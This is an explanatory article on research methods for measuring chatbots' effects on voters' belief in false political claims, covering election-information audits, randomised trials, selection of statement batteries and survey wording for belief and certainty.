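# Measuring whether chatbots change voters' belief in false political claims

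## What a trial of voters' beliefs has to measure

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language. Voters now ask them political questions, such as who is standing, what a party proposes, whether a rumour is true, and how to post a ballot. Some of the answers are wrong. A wrong answer damages public belief only if a voter reads it, accepts it, and would otherwise have believed something closer to the truth. A count of wrong answers measures none of these things, so it cannot show how badly chatbots misinform the public.

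To find out whether chatbots change voters' belief in false political claims, researchers have to ask voters what they believe and compare those who talked to a chatbot with similar voters who did not. Political scientists have run similar survey experiments for about two decades, and much of what they have learned is about how the measurement goes wrong.

### How many voters ask, and what they ask for

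*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible British voters in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Among those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to look up current affairs or political issues in the run-up to the vote, or 13% of all eligible voters. The figure depends on the question, though. When the researchers asked about sources of political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television.

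American figures vary much more. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of adults use chatbots for information about the election, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 people in mid-October. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May Change Research poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation, cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information.

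These numbers can all be right, because people don't always do what they plan to do, and "AI" may include the summaries that Google shows above its search results, which many people read without opening a chatbot. The 8% is probably the closest figure for a study of conversations. It is small but could grow, since about a quarter of Americans already use a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

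*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to label users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. Politics came up in 3.9% of the conversations. Users asked for information or an explanation in 64.7% of the political messages, for help with writing in 13.0%, and for work on a document, such as a summary or a translation, in 11.8%. They stated or argued an opinion in only 9.4%. In the largest collection, only 4.8% of the political conversations were about elections.

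The people in these collections had agreed to release their chats or had shared them publicly, so they don't represent voters in general. Of the chats that users chose to share, 18.7% were political. Still, people who discuss politics with a chatbot usually seem to be looking something up, so conclusions about everyday use should be cautious when they come from a trial in which the chatbot tries to persuade.

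### What the audits found

In an audit, researchers submit a fixed list of questions to several chatbots and grade the answers against the official record. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, is the most detailed audit from autumn 2026. In June, the researchers tested the free consumer versions of six models with questions in English and Spanish about ten US states, and collected 2,400 answers. Three quarters of the questions covered routine matters such as registration, identification and deadlines. Of the English answers to these questions, 29% were flawed: 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. In at least one of the two languages, every model wrongly said that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot merely because the date on its outer envelope was wrong or missing, although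 a court had ruled that out in 2025.

The remaining questions were leading ones that contained a false or misleading claim, for example about hacked voting machines or non-citizens on the voter rolls. The models did far better on these, refuting the claim in 91% of the English answers and affirming it in about 1%. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that chatbots also consistently pushed back on election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

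Both teams used familiar claims that journalists had repeatedly debunked, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to new ones. In at least one case, it didn't. In October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

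A second audit, by Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covered seven chatbots. McQue (2026) reported it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the October figures: 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. In the June audit, 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and de la Fuente and colleagues counted all of them as potentially misleading. The two audits used different chatbots and questions but found similar error rates, while the share of answers judged potentially misleading was about twice as high in the June audit.

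Audit figures are also easy to misread. Schaul and Duncan had six chatbots write more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the country. The guides didn't name the address's congressional district in 48% of cases and named the wrong one in 22% of the rest, so about 11% of all the guides gave a wrong district. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the 48% as an error rate. A guide that leaves out the district may be useless, but it doesn't give anyone a false belief about which district they live in.

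Other auditors measure something different. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covers two rounds of tests on whether ChatGPT and Google AI pointed voters to their state's official election website, which by the center's count happened less than half the time. All of these figures go out of date quickly. For example, a 20 October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a new feed of registration rules, deadlines and polling places inside ChatGPT, four months after de la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers.

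### Why an error rate is not an effect on beliefs

Suppose 1,000 voters each ask a chatbot whether a false claim about voting is true, and it wrongly confirms the claim in 12% of the conversations. Suppose also, unrealistically, that every voter believes the answer they get. Afterwards, 120 of them believe the claim. If 300 believed it beforehand, the chatbot has reduced the number of believers by 180. If only 50 did, it has increased the number by 70. The same error rate can therefore reduce or increase false belief, depending on how many voters believed the claim beforehand. If voters ignore the answers, the chatbot has no effect on their beliefs, whatever its error rate.

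A trial also has to measure what these voters would have done without the chatbot. Some would have searched the web and others would have asked a relative, and those sources are sometimes wrong too.

An auditor also has to write the questions, and small differences in a question change the answer. Utah's mail ballots have a field for a four-digit identification number. If a voter leaves it blank, officials can still confirm the voter's identity by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. How many voters learn about the check therefore depends on how they ask, which the auditors' list of questions can't show. The audit also used single questions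 with no follow-up, whereas real users often ask more.

Asking users doesn't solve the problem. In the British survey, 87% of people who had used chatbots for political information rated them accurate, and they split almost evenly on whether the chatbot had influenced their perspective. But a person who believed a false answer will also call it accurate, and nobody can observe what that person would have believed without asking the chatbot.

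### One false claim in a trial

A researcher wants to know whether talking to a chatbot makes Utah voters believe a false claim about postal voting in 2026 more or less: "Utah counts postal ballots without checking who sent them." These studies call each statement that respondents judge, whether true or false, an item. The item that the conversation will be about is the focal claim. Each voter's answer about how accurate the claim is, here on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), is a belief rating.

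The researcher recruits 2,000 voters and collects a belief rating from each. A computer then does the equivalent of tossing a coin for every voter. Heads, and the voter discusses the claim with a chatbot; these voters form the treatment group. Tails, and the voter chats with the same program about something unrelated, say cooking; these form the control group. Then everyone rates the claim again. With invented numbers:

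| | Average rating before | Average rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment group | 40 | 31 | −9 |
| Control group | 40 | 37 | −3 |

The estimated average effect is the difference between the two changes, (31 − 40) − (37 − 40) = −6 points. Belief fell by three points even in the control group, perhaps because the first question made people think, or because a news story came out that afternoon. Without the control group, the researcher would have attributed the full nine-point drop to the chatbot.

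People who choose to consult chatbots differ from people who don't. In the Change Research poll, young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan on consulting them. If young voters also think differently about postal ballots, a plain comparison of users with non-users mixes up the chatbot's effect with the effect of being young. Randomisation, the assignment of people to groups by chance alone, prevents this because age no longer influences who is assigned to use the chatbot. The groups still differ a little by chance, but these differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference chance could plausibly produce. Researchers can also use belief ratings taken beforehand to subtract much of the initial variation between people.

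An average effect can hide opposite effects on different voters. If the chatbot lowered the rating by 20 points for half the treatment group and raised it by 8 points for the other half, the average effect would be −6 points, and a headline that the chatbot corrects false beliefs would be wrong for half the group.

Luettgau and colleagues ran trials of this kind alongside their survey. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran another, which measured belief in false election claims among 5,432 registered US voters around the 2024 election.

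### Belief, attitude, intention and sharing

The Utah claim is either true or false, so a researcher can look up the state's procedure and establish that a voter who rates the claim at 90 is mistaken. Answers to many similar-sounding survey questions can't be checked this way. "Do you favour postal voting?" measures an attitude, which is an evaluation of something as good or bad. "Will you vote this November, and for whom?" measures an intention, and "Would you forward this post to a friend?" measures willingness to share.

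A chatbot can change how people vote without changing their factual beliefs, and it can correct a false belief without changing their vote. A voter might learn about the signature check, drop the false belief, and still dislike postal voting because ballots get lost in the mail. People who share a claim don't necessarily believe it, since they might forward it as a joke or to ask whether it's true. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, in which those who used the chatbot reported stronger intentions to vote and warmer feelings toward the other party's supporters. These outcomes are an intention and an attitude, so they don't show whether participants held fewer false beliefs about the election. Luettgau and colleagues used one set of statements to measure factual beliefs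 and separate sets for trust and political views.

### From the claim to the reported effect

Several steps separate the false claim as it circulates in Utah from the "−6 points" in a published article, and any of them can distort the result.

1. Researchers choose the statements and settle which are true. A sentence about dates on Pennsylvania envelopes changed from true to false with a court ruling, and a respondent who is a year behind would look misinformed.
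2. They word the question. A rating of 60 may come from someone who half believes the claim or from someone who has never thought about it and is guessing. Only a false belief held with some confidence counts as a misperception.
3. The respondent decides what to report. A voter who dislikes postal voting may rate the claim higher than they privately believe it, to register the dislike.
4. Researchers turn ratings into a score. A chatbot that made people doubt everything would lower the rating of the Utah claim, and would lower the ratings of true statements about postal voting along with it.
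5. They interpret differences between the parties. If Republicans move less than Democrats, partisan bias is one explanation. Another is that the two groups started with different information.
6. The conversation takes place, or partly does. The chatbot may never mention the signature check, and some participants will type one line and leave.
7. The control group does something with its time. Six points better than a chat about cooking could turn out to be no better than ten minutes with a search engine.
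8. Time passes before anyone votes. The six points may have shrunk to two within a month, and the people who come back to answer the follow-up survey may not be typical of those who started.

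## Choosing the true and false statements

The Utah claim about postal ballots is a single item. To draw conclusions about false political claims in general, a researcher needs many of them, along with true statements to detect whether a chatbot just makes people doubt everything. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend a mix of both for this reason in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing the full set of statements, called the battery, and their choice can decide the result.

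### Where the statements come from

False items usually come from fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which investigate circulating claims and publish a verdict. Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) list all 30 headlines from their survey in the *Online Appendix* to their study of fake news in the 2016 US election. They took false headlines from these two fact-checkers and from press coverage of fake news. They took true headlines from the Guardian's election timeline and from lesser-known stories that the fact-checkers had confirmed. In one of the lesser-known stories, Hillary Clinton's first name was misspelled on ballots in an Arkansas county so that it contained the word "liar". Such stories match the false ones better than the timeline stories do, because a claim that needed checking is usually odd enough to doubt.

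Fact-checkers cover only a small share of claims, and outsiders can't easily tell how they choose them. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, collected 775,282 items from Google News between October 2019 and May 2020. For the same months, three fact-checkers' archives yielded 710 items with a clear verdict of true or false.

Fact-checked claims can also bias a chatbot trial, because the chatbot may have learnt the published verdict in training or may find it with a web search. Chatbots usually rebut claims that have been debunked many times but can repeat new ones, as happened with the fake video about James Talarico. A set of statements taken entirely from fact-checkers' archives will probably make chatbots look better than they would if tested on rumours from the last week of a campaign.

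Researchers can also use fresh claims, though these are harder to collect. In *An Ecologically and Externally Valid Approach to Assessing Belief in Popular Misinformation*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues used an algorithm to pick the most popular article of the past 24 hours from each of five groups of news sites, three of them low-quality. Respondents and six professional fact-checkers judged the articles within 48 hours of publication, and the fact-checkers' most common verdict determined each article's status. Respondents called the false or misleading articles true 33.2% of the time, compared with about 22% in earlier research.

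The articles' recency doesn't seem to explain the gap, since people may believe such articles slightly more when they see them months later. Belief was considerably lower for political articles alone, and it was also lower when people saw just the headline and opening lines. So the topic and format of the items matter, as well as their truth.

### Matching, balancing and pretesting

Researchers try to match true and false items on familiarity, and also on plausibility. If the true items come from front pages and the false ones from obscure websites, respondents can score well by calling everything familiar true. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants were much more likely to rate a headline as true if they had seen or heard about it before. They judged familiar headlines more accurately when they were true, and unfamiliar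 headlines more accurately when they were false.

To do this, researchers need a pretest, in which a separate group rates a long list of candidate items before the main study. The raters report whether they have heard each claim, how accurate it seems, and which party it helps. Clemm von Hohenberg asked 385 raters to assume that each item was entirely accurate and then to place it between "liberals" and "conservatives". Without that assumption, raters might confuse whom a claim helps with whether they believe it. Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, pretested 224 headlines as a model for others, and warned that researchers' own biases easily affect which items they choose.

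The researcher then fills a grid with equal numbers of items in each cell. These examples are from Allcott and Gentzkow's list, shortened:

| | Helps Clinton | Helps Trump |
|---|---|---|
| True | Trump's tax plan would raise taxes for 51% of single parents, on one projection | Trump's campaign gave food and supplies to hurricane victims |
| False, in circulation | Trump threatened to deport a Puerto Rican Broadway star | Pope Francis endorsed Trump |
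| False, invented for the survey | A court found Trump Foundation staff guilty of spending funds on parties | A court found Clinton Foundation staff guilty of spending funds on parties |

A set of headlines can be balanced by truth and party and still be unrepresentative. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* describes a set of 16 headlines from a pretested pool of 225, with four for each combination of truth and party. The researchers chose headlines on which Republicans and Democrats disagreed a lot, because they wanted to study partisan bias. The set suits that purpose, but it would exaggerate how far apart the parties are on an ordinary headline.

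Researchers often score people on discernment, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. If researchers match the two sets on plausibility, so that pretest raters find them equally accurate, those raters' discernment is zero by design. The level of discernment in the main study then means very little. The difference between the treatment and control groups can still be informative, because both groups rate the same items.

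### Claims that nobody ever made

The invented headlines in the table are placebos that never circulated, so nobody can have seen them reported. Allcott and Gentzkow showed each respondent 15 of the 30 headlines and asked whether they recalled seeing each one before the election and whether they had thought it was true.

Respondents said they recalled seeing 15.3% of the fake headlines that had actually circulated and 14.1% of the invented ones that never had. They said they both recalled and believed 7.9% of the circulated headlines and 8.3% of the invented ones. Nearly all the apparent memory of fake news was therefore the kind of answer people also give about stories that never existed. They may find a headline plausible and conclude they must have seen it, or they may be guessing.

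Subtracting the recall rate for invented headlines from the rate for fake headlines that had circulated gives the estimated share of people who had actually seen the average fake headline, 1.2%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, includes zero and extends up to 2.9%. The estimate assumes that people remember the fake headlines they saw and that the invented headlines are as plausible as the ones that circulated. Allcott and Gentzkow used a pilot survey to make the headlines similarly plausible. But people forget headlines, so true exposure was probably higher than 1.2%.

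The researcher could use the same method in the Utah trial by adding an invented claim about postal voting that the chatbot never discusses. If the conversation lowers belief in both the invented claim and the false claim it does discuss by six points, voters have probably become warier of such claims in general. If belief in the invented claim doesn't change, they more likely learnt about the signature check.

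Invented claims can be hard to prove false. One of Allcott and Gentzkow's placebos was the claim that the FBI director had secretly communicated with a candidate about an investigation. They could confirm that nobody had reported this, but that doesn't quite prove it false. Researchers who show voters falsehoods about real people should also correct the falsehoods afterwards, as Clemm von Hohenberg did by telling participants which items were false.

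### How selection changes the result

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles in which 194,438 participants rated 2,167 news items. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread). They were more likely to err by doubting true news than by believing false news.

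Almost all of these studies took their false items from fact-checkers. Three of the articles instead used headlines collected from news outlets in real time, and in those, people were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing the headlines. People may have done well on average partly because the false headlines chosen were easy to spot.

Researchers sometimes deliberately choose true and false items that are easy to tell apart. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* used true stories that raters found more accurate than all the false ones, dropping items until the two groups' ratings no longer overlapped. This was reasonable for a study of sharing, but in a chatbot trial it would make voters look well informed at the start and leave little room for improvement. If voters already rate the true items at 90 out of 100,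 even a perfect chatbot can add only ten points.

Comparisons between parties are distorted when most of the false statements favor one side. Suppose Republicans and Democrats are equally gullible, and both rate their belief in false statements at 40 when the statement favors their own party and 30 when it doesn't. With four false statements favoring each party, both groups average 35. With six favoring Republicans and two favoring Democrats, Republicans average 37.5 and Democrats 32.5, a five-point gap caused entirely by the choice of statements.

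Clemm von Hohenberg surveyed 1,393 Americans, who rated items drawn at random from a pool of 80 in which the false items leaned conservative. On a scale from 0 to 6, the most liberal respondents rated true items 1.13 points above false ones, while the most conservative rated them only 0.60 points above. This difference between liberals and conservatives tended to disappear in subsets of the data that balanced the false items politically.

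Researchers need a balanced set of statements to compare how the two parties' voters reason. To estimate how many false beliefs chatbots correct or create, they need claims in roughly the proportions that voters meet them. If the false claims in circulation mostly suit one party, that party's voters face more falsehoods that appeal to them, and a balanced set hides this. Clemm von Hohenberg's solution is to sample widely, measure which side each statement favours, and report results with and without balancing.

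Even when a set of statements is balanced, the result can depend on which statements were chosen. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed a much-cited study in which Clinton supporters were better than Trump supporters at telling 12 true headlines from 12 false ones. He repeated the test on 500 random draws of 16 headlines, keeping the balance of truth and party in each. The Democratic advantage was statistically significant in only 49.2% of the draws, though some of that is because scores based on fewer headlines are noisier.

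### A battery is a sample of claims

Researchers report a margin of error because a different group of voters would have given a slightly different result. A different group of claims would also have changed the result, but the usual margin often doesn't account for this.

Suppose a chatbot's effect on belief varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of t points. The average effect over T true items, drawn independently from a large pool, then has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of t²/T. For F false items it is t²/F. The effect on discernment is one average minus the other, and the variances of independent quantities add up even when the quantities are subtracted. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, therefore can't fall below

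t × √(1/T + 1/F)

however many people take part. More participants reduce only the part of the error that comes from sampling people.

Take t = 4 points, an invented but plausible figure:

| Battery | Smallest possible standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 true and 8 false items | 4 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 2.0 points | ±3.9 points |
| 40 true and 40 false items | 4 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.9 points | ±1.8 points |

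With the smaller battery, a study could easily miss a true improvement of three points, even with a million voters. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) reports the same pattern in simulations of experiments on speech. With 90 items, 84 online participants gave an 80% chance of detecting one of the effects. With 40 items, that chance levelled off well below 80%, however many participants the researchers added.

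Assuming that a treatment has the same effect on every item also produces false discoveries. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) simulates a treatment that raises scores on some test items, lowers them on others and has no effect on average. An analysis that made this assumption should have found a spurious effect 5% of the time, but did so more often at every level of test precision. Guay and colleagues recommend standard errors that allow for correlation between ratings of the same headline and between ratings by the same person.

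Researchers rarely draw claims at random, but according to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), the formula still applies as long as they could have chosen other items. There is no floor if the conclusion is only about the chosen claims. For example, if election officials in Utah want to know about three particular rumours, a trial of those three doesn't need to account for others.

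This matters most when the conversation covers only one claim. The Utah trial found a fall of six points. As an estimate for false claims in general, with t = 4, its standard error is at least 4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −14 to +2. Spreading the same 2,000 voters across 40 focal claims would reduce the minimum standard error to 4/√40, or about 0.6 points. Voters would not have to answer more questions. Clemm von Hohenberg's respondents, for example, each rated only eight items from the pool of 80. For the same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications of such experiments use new items as well as new people.

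### Claims that participants name themselves

A fixed list of claims includes many that a given voter has never thought about. Several chatbot trials avoid this by letting participants supply the claim to be tested. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) used this approach after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within 11 days of each event, participants described what they thought had happened and why. A language model condensed each answer into a statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

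Half the participants then talked with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue them out of conspiracy beliefs. A quarter read 15 sourced facts about the event. The remaining quarter debated with the chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. Afterwards everyone rated their own statement again and answered the same three fixed questions as before. The table gives the effect of the debunking conversation in points on a 0–100 scale. An asterisk marks differences that weren't statistically significant.

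| | Trump: against cats and dogs | Trump: against fact list | Kirk: against cats and dogs | Kirk: against fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own statement | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| There is a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| There are hidden or undisclosed factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

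Compared with the unrelated chat, the results were almost the same for the participants' own statements and the fixed statement about a cover-up, which is some reassurance about the method. More people abandoned the debunking conversation than the other tasks (32, compared with 3 and 0, in the Trump study). Costello and colleagues kept these people in the analysis and assumed their beliefs hadn't changed.

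Claims in participants' own words are certain to be relevant, but they make changes in belief hard to compare between people. One person may have written that the Secret Service was hiding its mistakes, and another that the shooting was staged. A seven-point drop in belief counts the same for both, although the first claim is far more reasonable. Two groups of voters may also differ in how much their beliefs change only because they named different claims.

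Researchers usually exclude true beliefs from the analysis as well. Costello and colleagues used a language model to identify conspiratorial answers and analysed only the participants who gave them, who numbered 472 of 789 in the Trump study and 1,042 of 1,982 in the Kirk study. Their results therefore can't show whether the same chatbot would also talk people out of true beliefs. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking each voter for one claim and also giving every voter the same set of true and false statements.

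### Claims whose truth nobody has settled

Both events happened after the chatbots' training, so Costello and colleagues added information about them to the chatbots' instructions. They sorted this information into confirmed facts, claims that investigators had debunked (such as false identifications of the gunman), and open questions (such as the motive). They didn't sort the participants' claims in this way, and they counted a fall in belief as a success whatever the claim's status.

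For some claims that is hard to justify. A few days after the attack on Trump, with the gunman's motive unknown, there probably were undisclosed factors behind it. A participant who went from 70 to 62 on that question may have moved away from the truth. With little evidence available, the chatbot relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution about what nobody yet knew. Someone persuaded by that advice should end up unsure, with a rating near the middle of the scale instead of at zero. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding events may turn out to be real conspiracies.

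Chatbots are also more likely to be wrong about recent events. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the chatbot claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, but excluding them made little difference to the immediate effects.

They also returned to the participants later and asked about new events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, participants who had the debunking conversation were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk study, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. A 3.3-point fall in belief in general conspiracy theories shrank to 2.3 points, and was no longer significant, once they adjusted for which participants had come back. Costello and colleagues call the evidence of carry-over suggestive.

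Unsettled claims should be included because they are common in the last days of a campaign, but they need separate scoring. Aslett and colleagues let both their fact-checkers and their respondents answer "could not determine". A trial could do the same, keep the unsettled claims out of the discernment score, and grade them again when better evidence arrives. For example, if a rumour about missing ballots spread in Utah on election night, a voter who rated it at 50 before the count was finished would have given a good answer.

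## Wording the belief question and recording certainty

A rating of 50 can also come from a voter who has never heard of the missing ballots and wants to get to the next question. Researchers can't tell the two voters apart unless the questionnaire asked for more than the rating. Each of the usual belief questions loses some information in this way.

### Five ways to ask about the Utah claim

| Question | What it captures | How it can fail |
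|---|---|---|
| "Utah counts postal ballots without checking who sent them. Agree or disagree?" | Willingness to endorse the sentence | Some people agree with whatever they read |
| "Is this claim accurate?" | A judgement of the sentence as written | One wrong detail can sink a claim that the respondent accepts in substance |
| "Do you believe this?" | Personal acceptance | It can sound like a question about loyalty |
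| "True, false or don't know?" | Which way the respondent leans, if at all | A hunch and a conviction look the same |
| "How likely is this to be true, from 0 to 100?" | Direction and strength in one number | 50 can mean "the evidence is even" or "no idea" |

The choice between "accurate" and "believe" probably matters little for a claim about postal procedure, and more for a claim about a candidate.

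Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* finds that political scientists frequently overlook it. To measure it, researchers show some people a claim and others its negation. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) tested pairs such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". If people responded only to the content, the share accepting the first statement would equal the share rejecting the second. Among 2,193 respondents from the survey platform Lucid, measured belief was about 12 points higher with the original wording than with the negated one. Among 3,036 respondents from Bovitz, a higher-quality panel, it was about 5 points higher.

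Using both wordings largely solves the problem. If 46% of respondents endorse the claim under one wording and 34% under the other, the average is 40%, and the tendency to agree cancels out if it is equally strong in both.

Some of the tendency to agree comes from respondents who aren't reading carefully. On Lucid, respondents who reported a postgraduate degree seemed the most prone to agree, which contradicts decades of earlier research. The pattern disappeared on Bovitz, so Cruz and colleagues attribute it to inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Restricting the Lucid sample to people who passed every attention check weakened the pattern but didn't remove it.

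The two groups in a chatbot trial are equally prone to agree with statements before the conversation, but not necessarily afterwards. If people agree by default when they don't know the answer, a chatbot that teaches them the answer also stops them from doing this. The trial would then overstate the fall in belief in false claims and understate the rise in belief in true ones.

True/false questions without a "don't know" option force people who don't know the answer to guess. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ? (2025)*, a French work on how people talk about fake news, cites evidence that leaving out the option and encouraging guesses raises the share of wrong answers from 16% to 25%. Only 5% of people were both wrong and confident. Researchers disagree about whether people who are reluctant to commit themselves choose "don't know" even when they know the answer.

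Numerical scales have a similar problem at the midpoint. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos (2026)* describes a trial in which researchers converted five-point answers to a scale from −1 to +1 and scored "don't know" as 0, the same as the midpoint. That is reasonable for calculating an average, but a participant who goes from having no idea to weighing both sides shows no change. The researchers also asked participants how confident they were after each answer, which can help to distinguish not knowing from being undecided.

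Asking people how certain they are may also discourage them from looking up answers. In an analysis published by YouGov, a polling company, people were less likely to do so when the question asked how certain they were than when they got a multiple-choice question with a follow-up. This matters in a chatbot trial because participants in the control group can easily open a chatbot in another tab.

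### Uninformed or misinformed

In *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) call people misinformed only if they confidently hold wrong beliefs. Suppose two voters both call the Utah claim true, but one had never thought about it and guessed, while the other has repeated it to friends for two years. By this definition, only the second voter is misinformed. The first is uninformed, because they hold no factual belief about the matter even though they gave an answer. In their evidence on welfare, misinformation made it harder to teach people the correct facts.

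A chatbot only has to supply a fact to a voter who guessed that a false claim was true, whereas a voter who believed the claim has to give up that belief. If researchers count both as believers, they may conclude that the chatbot corrected misperceptions when it mostly filled gaps in people's knowledge. They can ask people how certain they are and count only the certain ones as misinformed, but this works less well than it should.

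### What a claim of certainty is worth

Graham (2022), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked people the same factual questions twice, between a week and a year apart. Someone who firmly believes a falsehood should still believe it the second time. He measured stability as the probability people later assigned to the answer they first chose. A voter who first chooses "true" scores 0.80 if they are 80% sure of "true" when asked again, and 0.20 if they are 80% sure of "false". People who have no idea should average about 0.5.

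The first study used a simpler measure, whether people picked the same answer again. It asked 1,749 Americans which of four programmes received the least federal money, and only 28.4% correctly chose foreign aid. Those who were wrong were almost as certain as those who were right (2.83 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). One to three weeks later, 65.1% of the people who had been right gave the same answer, compared with 48.6% of those who had been wrong. More certain people were more likely to repeat a right answer, but certainty made almost no difference to whether people repeated a wrong one.

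Graham then asked about political controversies, such as whether Barack Obama had ever released his birth certificate. People who answered wrongly gave their answer a probability of 0.74 at first and 0.55 when asked again. For correct answers, the probability fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. One Republican was 87% certain that Obama had never released the certificate, reasoning that otherwise there would be no controversy, but when asked again was 75% certain that he had. Graham calls such answers "miseducated" guesses, which people work out on the spot from related but misleading knowledge.

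The largest surveys, with 2,999 people, covered disputed claims about science and COVID-19, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They also covered falsehoods that nobody campaigns for, such as that electrons are larger than atoms or that lasers work by focusing sound waves. The table includes only people who said they were 100% certain the first time they were asked.

| First answer | Average probability given to it later |
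|---|---|
| Right, uncontested science | 0.955 |
| Right, disputed topic | 0.927 |
| Wrong, disputed topic | 0.771 |

People who were certain that vaccines cause autism gave answers no more stable than those of people who were certain of a false claim about the size of electrons. Few Americans are likely to hold firm misperceptions about electrons, so a claim of complete certainty probably isn't enough to show a misperception.

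The certainty scale seems to work, since people who were certain and right mostly stayed that way. People may also have learnt the truth between interviews. But when Graham measured belief a second way within the same survey, with money at stake, he found similar results for wrong answers that suited the respondent's party.

The results varied a lot between questions. When asked again, people who had denied that global temperatures had risen thought, on average, that they probably had. But people who had been certain that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still gave that false claim a probability of 0.86. Wrong answers that suited a person's party were more stable than other wrong answers. Researchers therefore have to test each question separately.

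Some people in the group may firmly believe these claims even though the average is 0.77. The average would be the same if 54% of the group never wavered and the other 46% guessed with even odds. But a researcher who counted everyone in the group as misinformed would then be wrong about nearly half of them.

Practice with the certainty scale helps a little. Graham gave half the participants a training exercise, which typically took about a minute, with four short stories about people answering a question on petrol prices. In one, a city dweller without a car has no idea of the price, and participants learn that the right certainty is 50%. The training raised the correlation between people's first and second ratings of false beliefs from a very low 0.149 to 0.205, an increase of nearly 40%.

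### Partisan gaps that the format creates

People who don't know the answer to a political question may guess in a way that suits their party. Someone who doesn't know whether unemployment rose under a president they dislike, for example, may well assume that it did. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, tested how much this contributes to apparent disagreement between the parties. They randomly assigned people to different versions of nine political questions, such as where Obama was born. They measured the gap between the parties as how much more often people answered correctly when the right answer suited their party.

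| Version of the questions | Partisan gap |
|---|---|
| No "don't know"; says that some people believe the false answer; gives background information | 35 points |
| As above, without saying what some people believe | 38 points |
| "Don't know" offered; introduction discourages guessing; background information kept | 21 points |
| As above, without the background information | 22 points |
| Scale from 0 to 10; only complete certainty in the right answer counts as knowledge | about 10 points |

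The gap fell by 14 points, or 40%, from the first version to the third. The "don't know" option and the new introduction were added together, so the experiment can't show which of them reduced the gap. Most published polls use neither. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered a "don't know" option.

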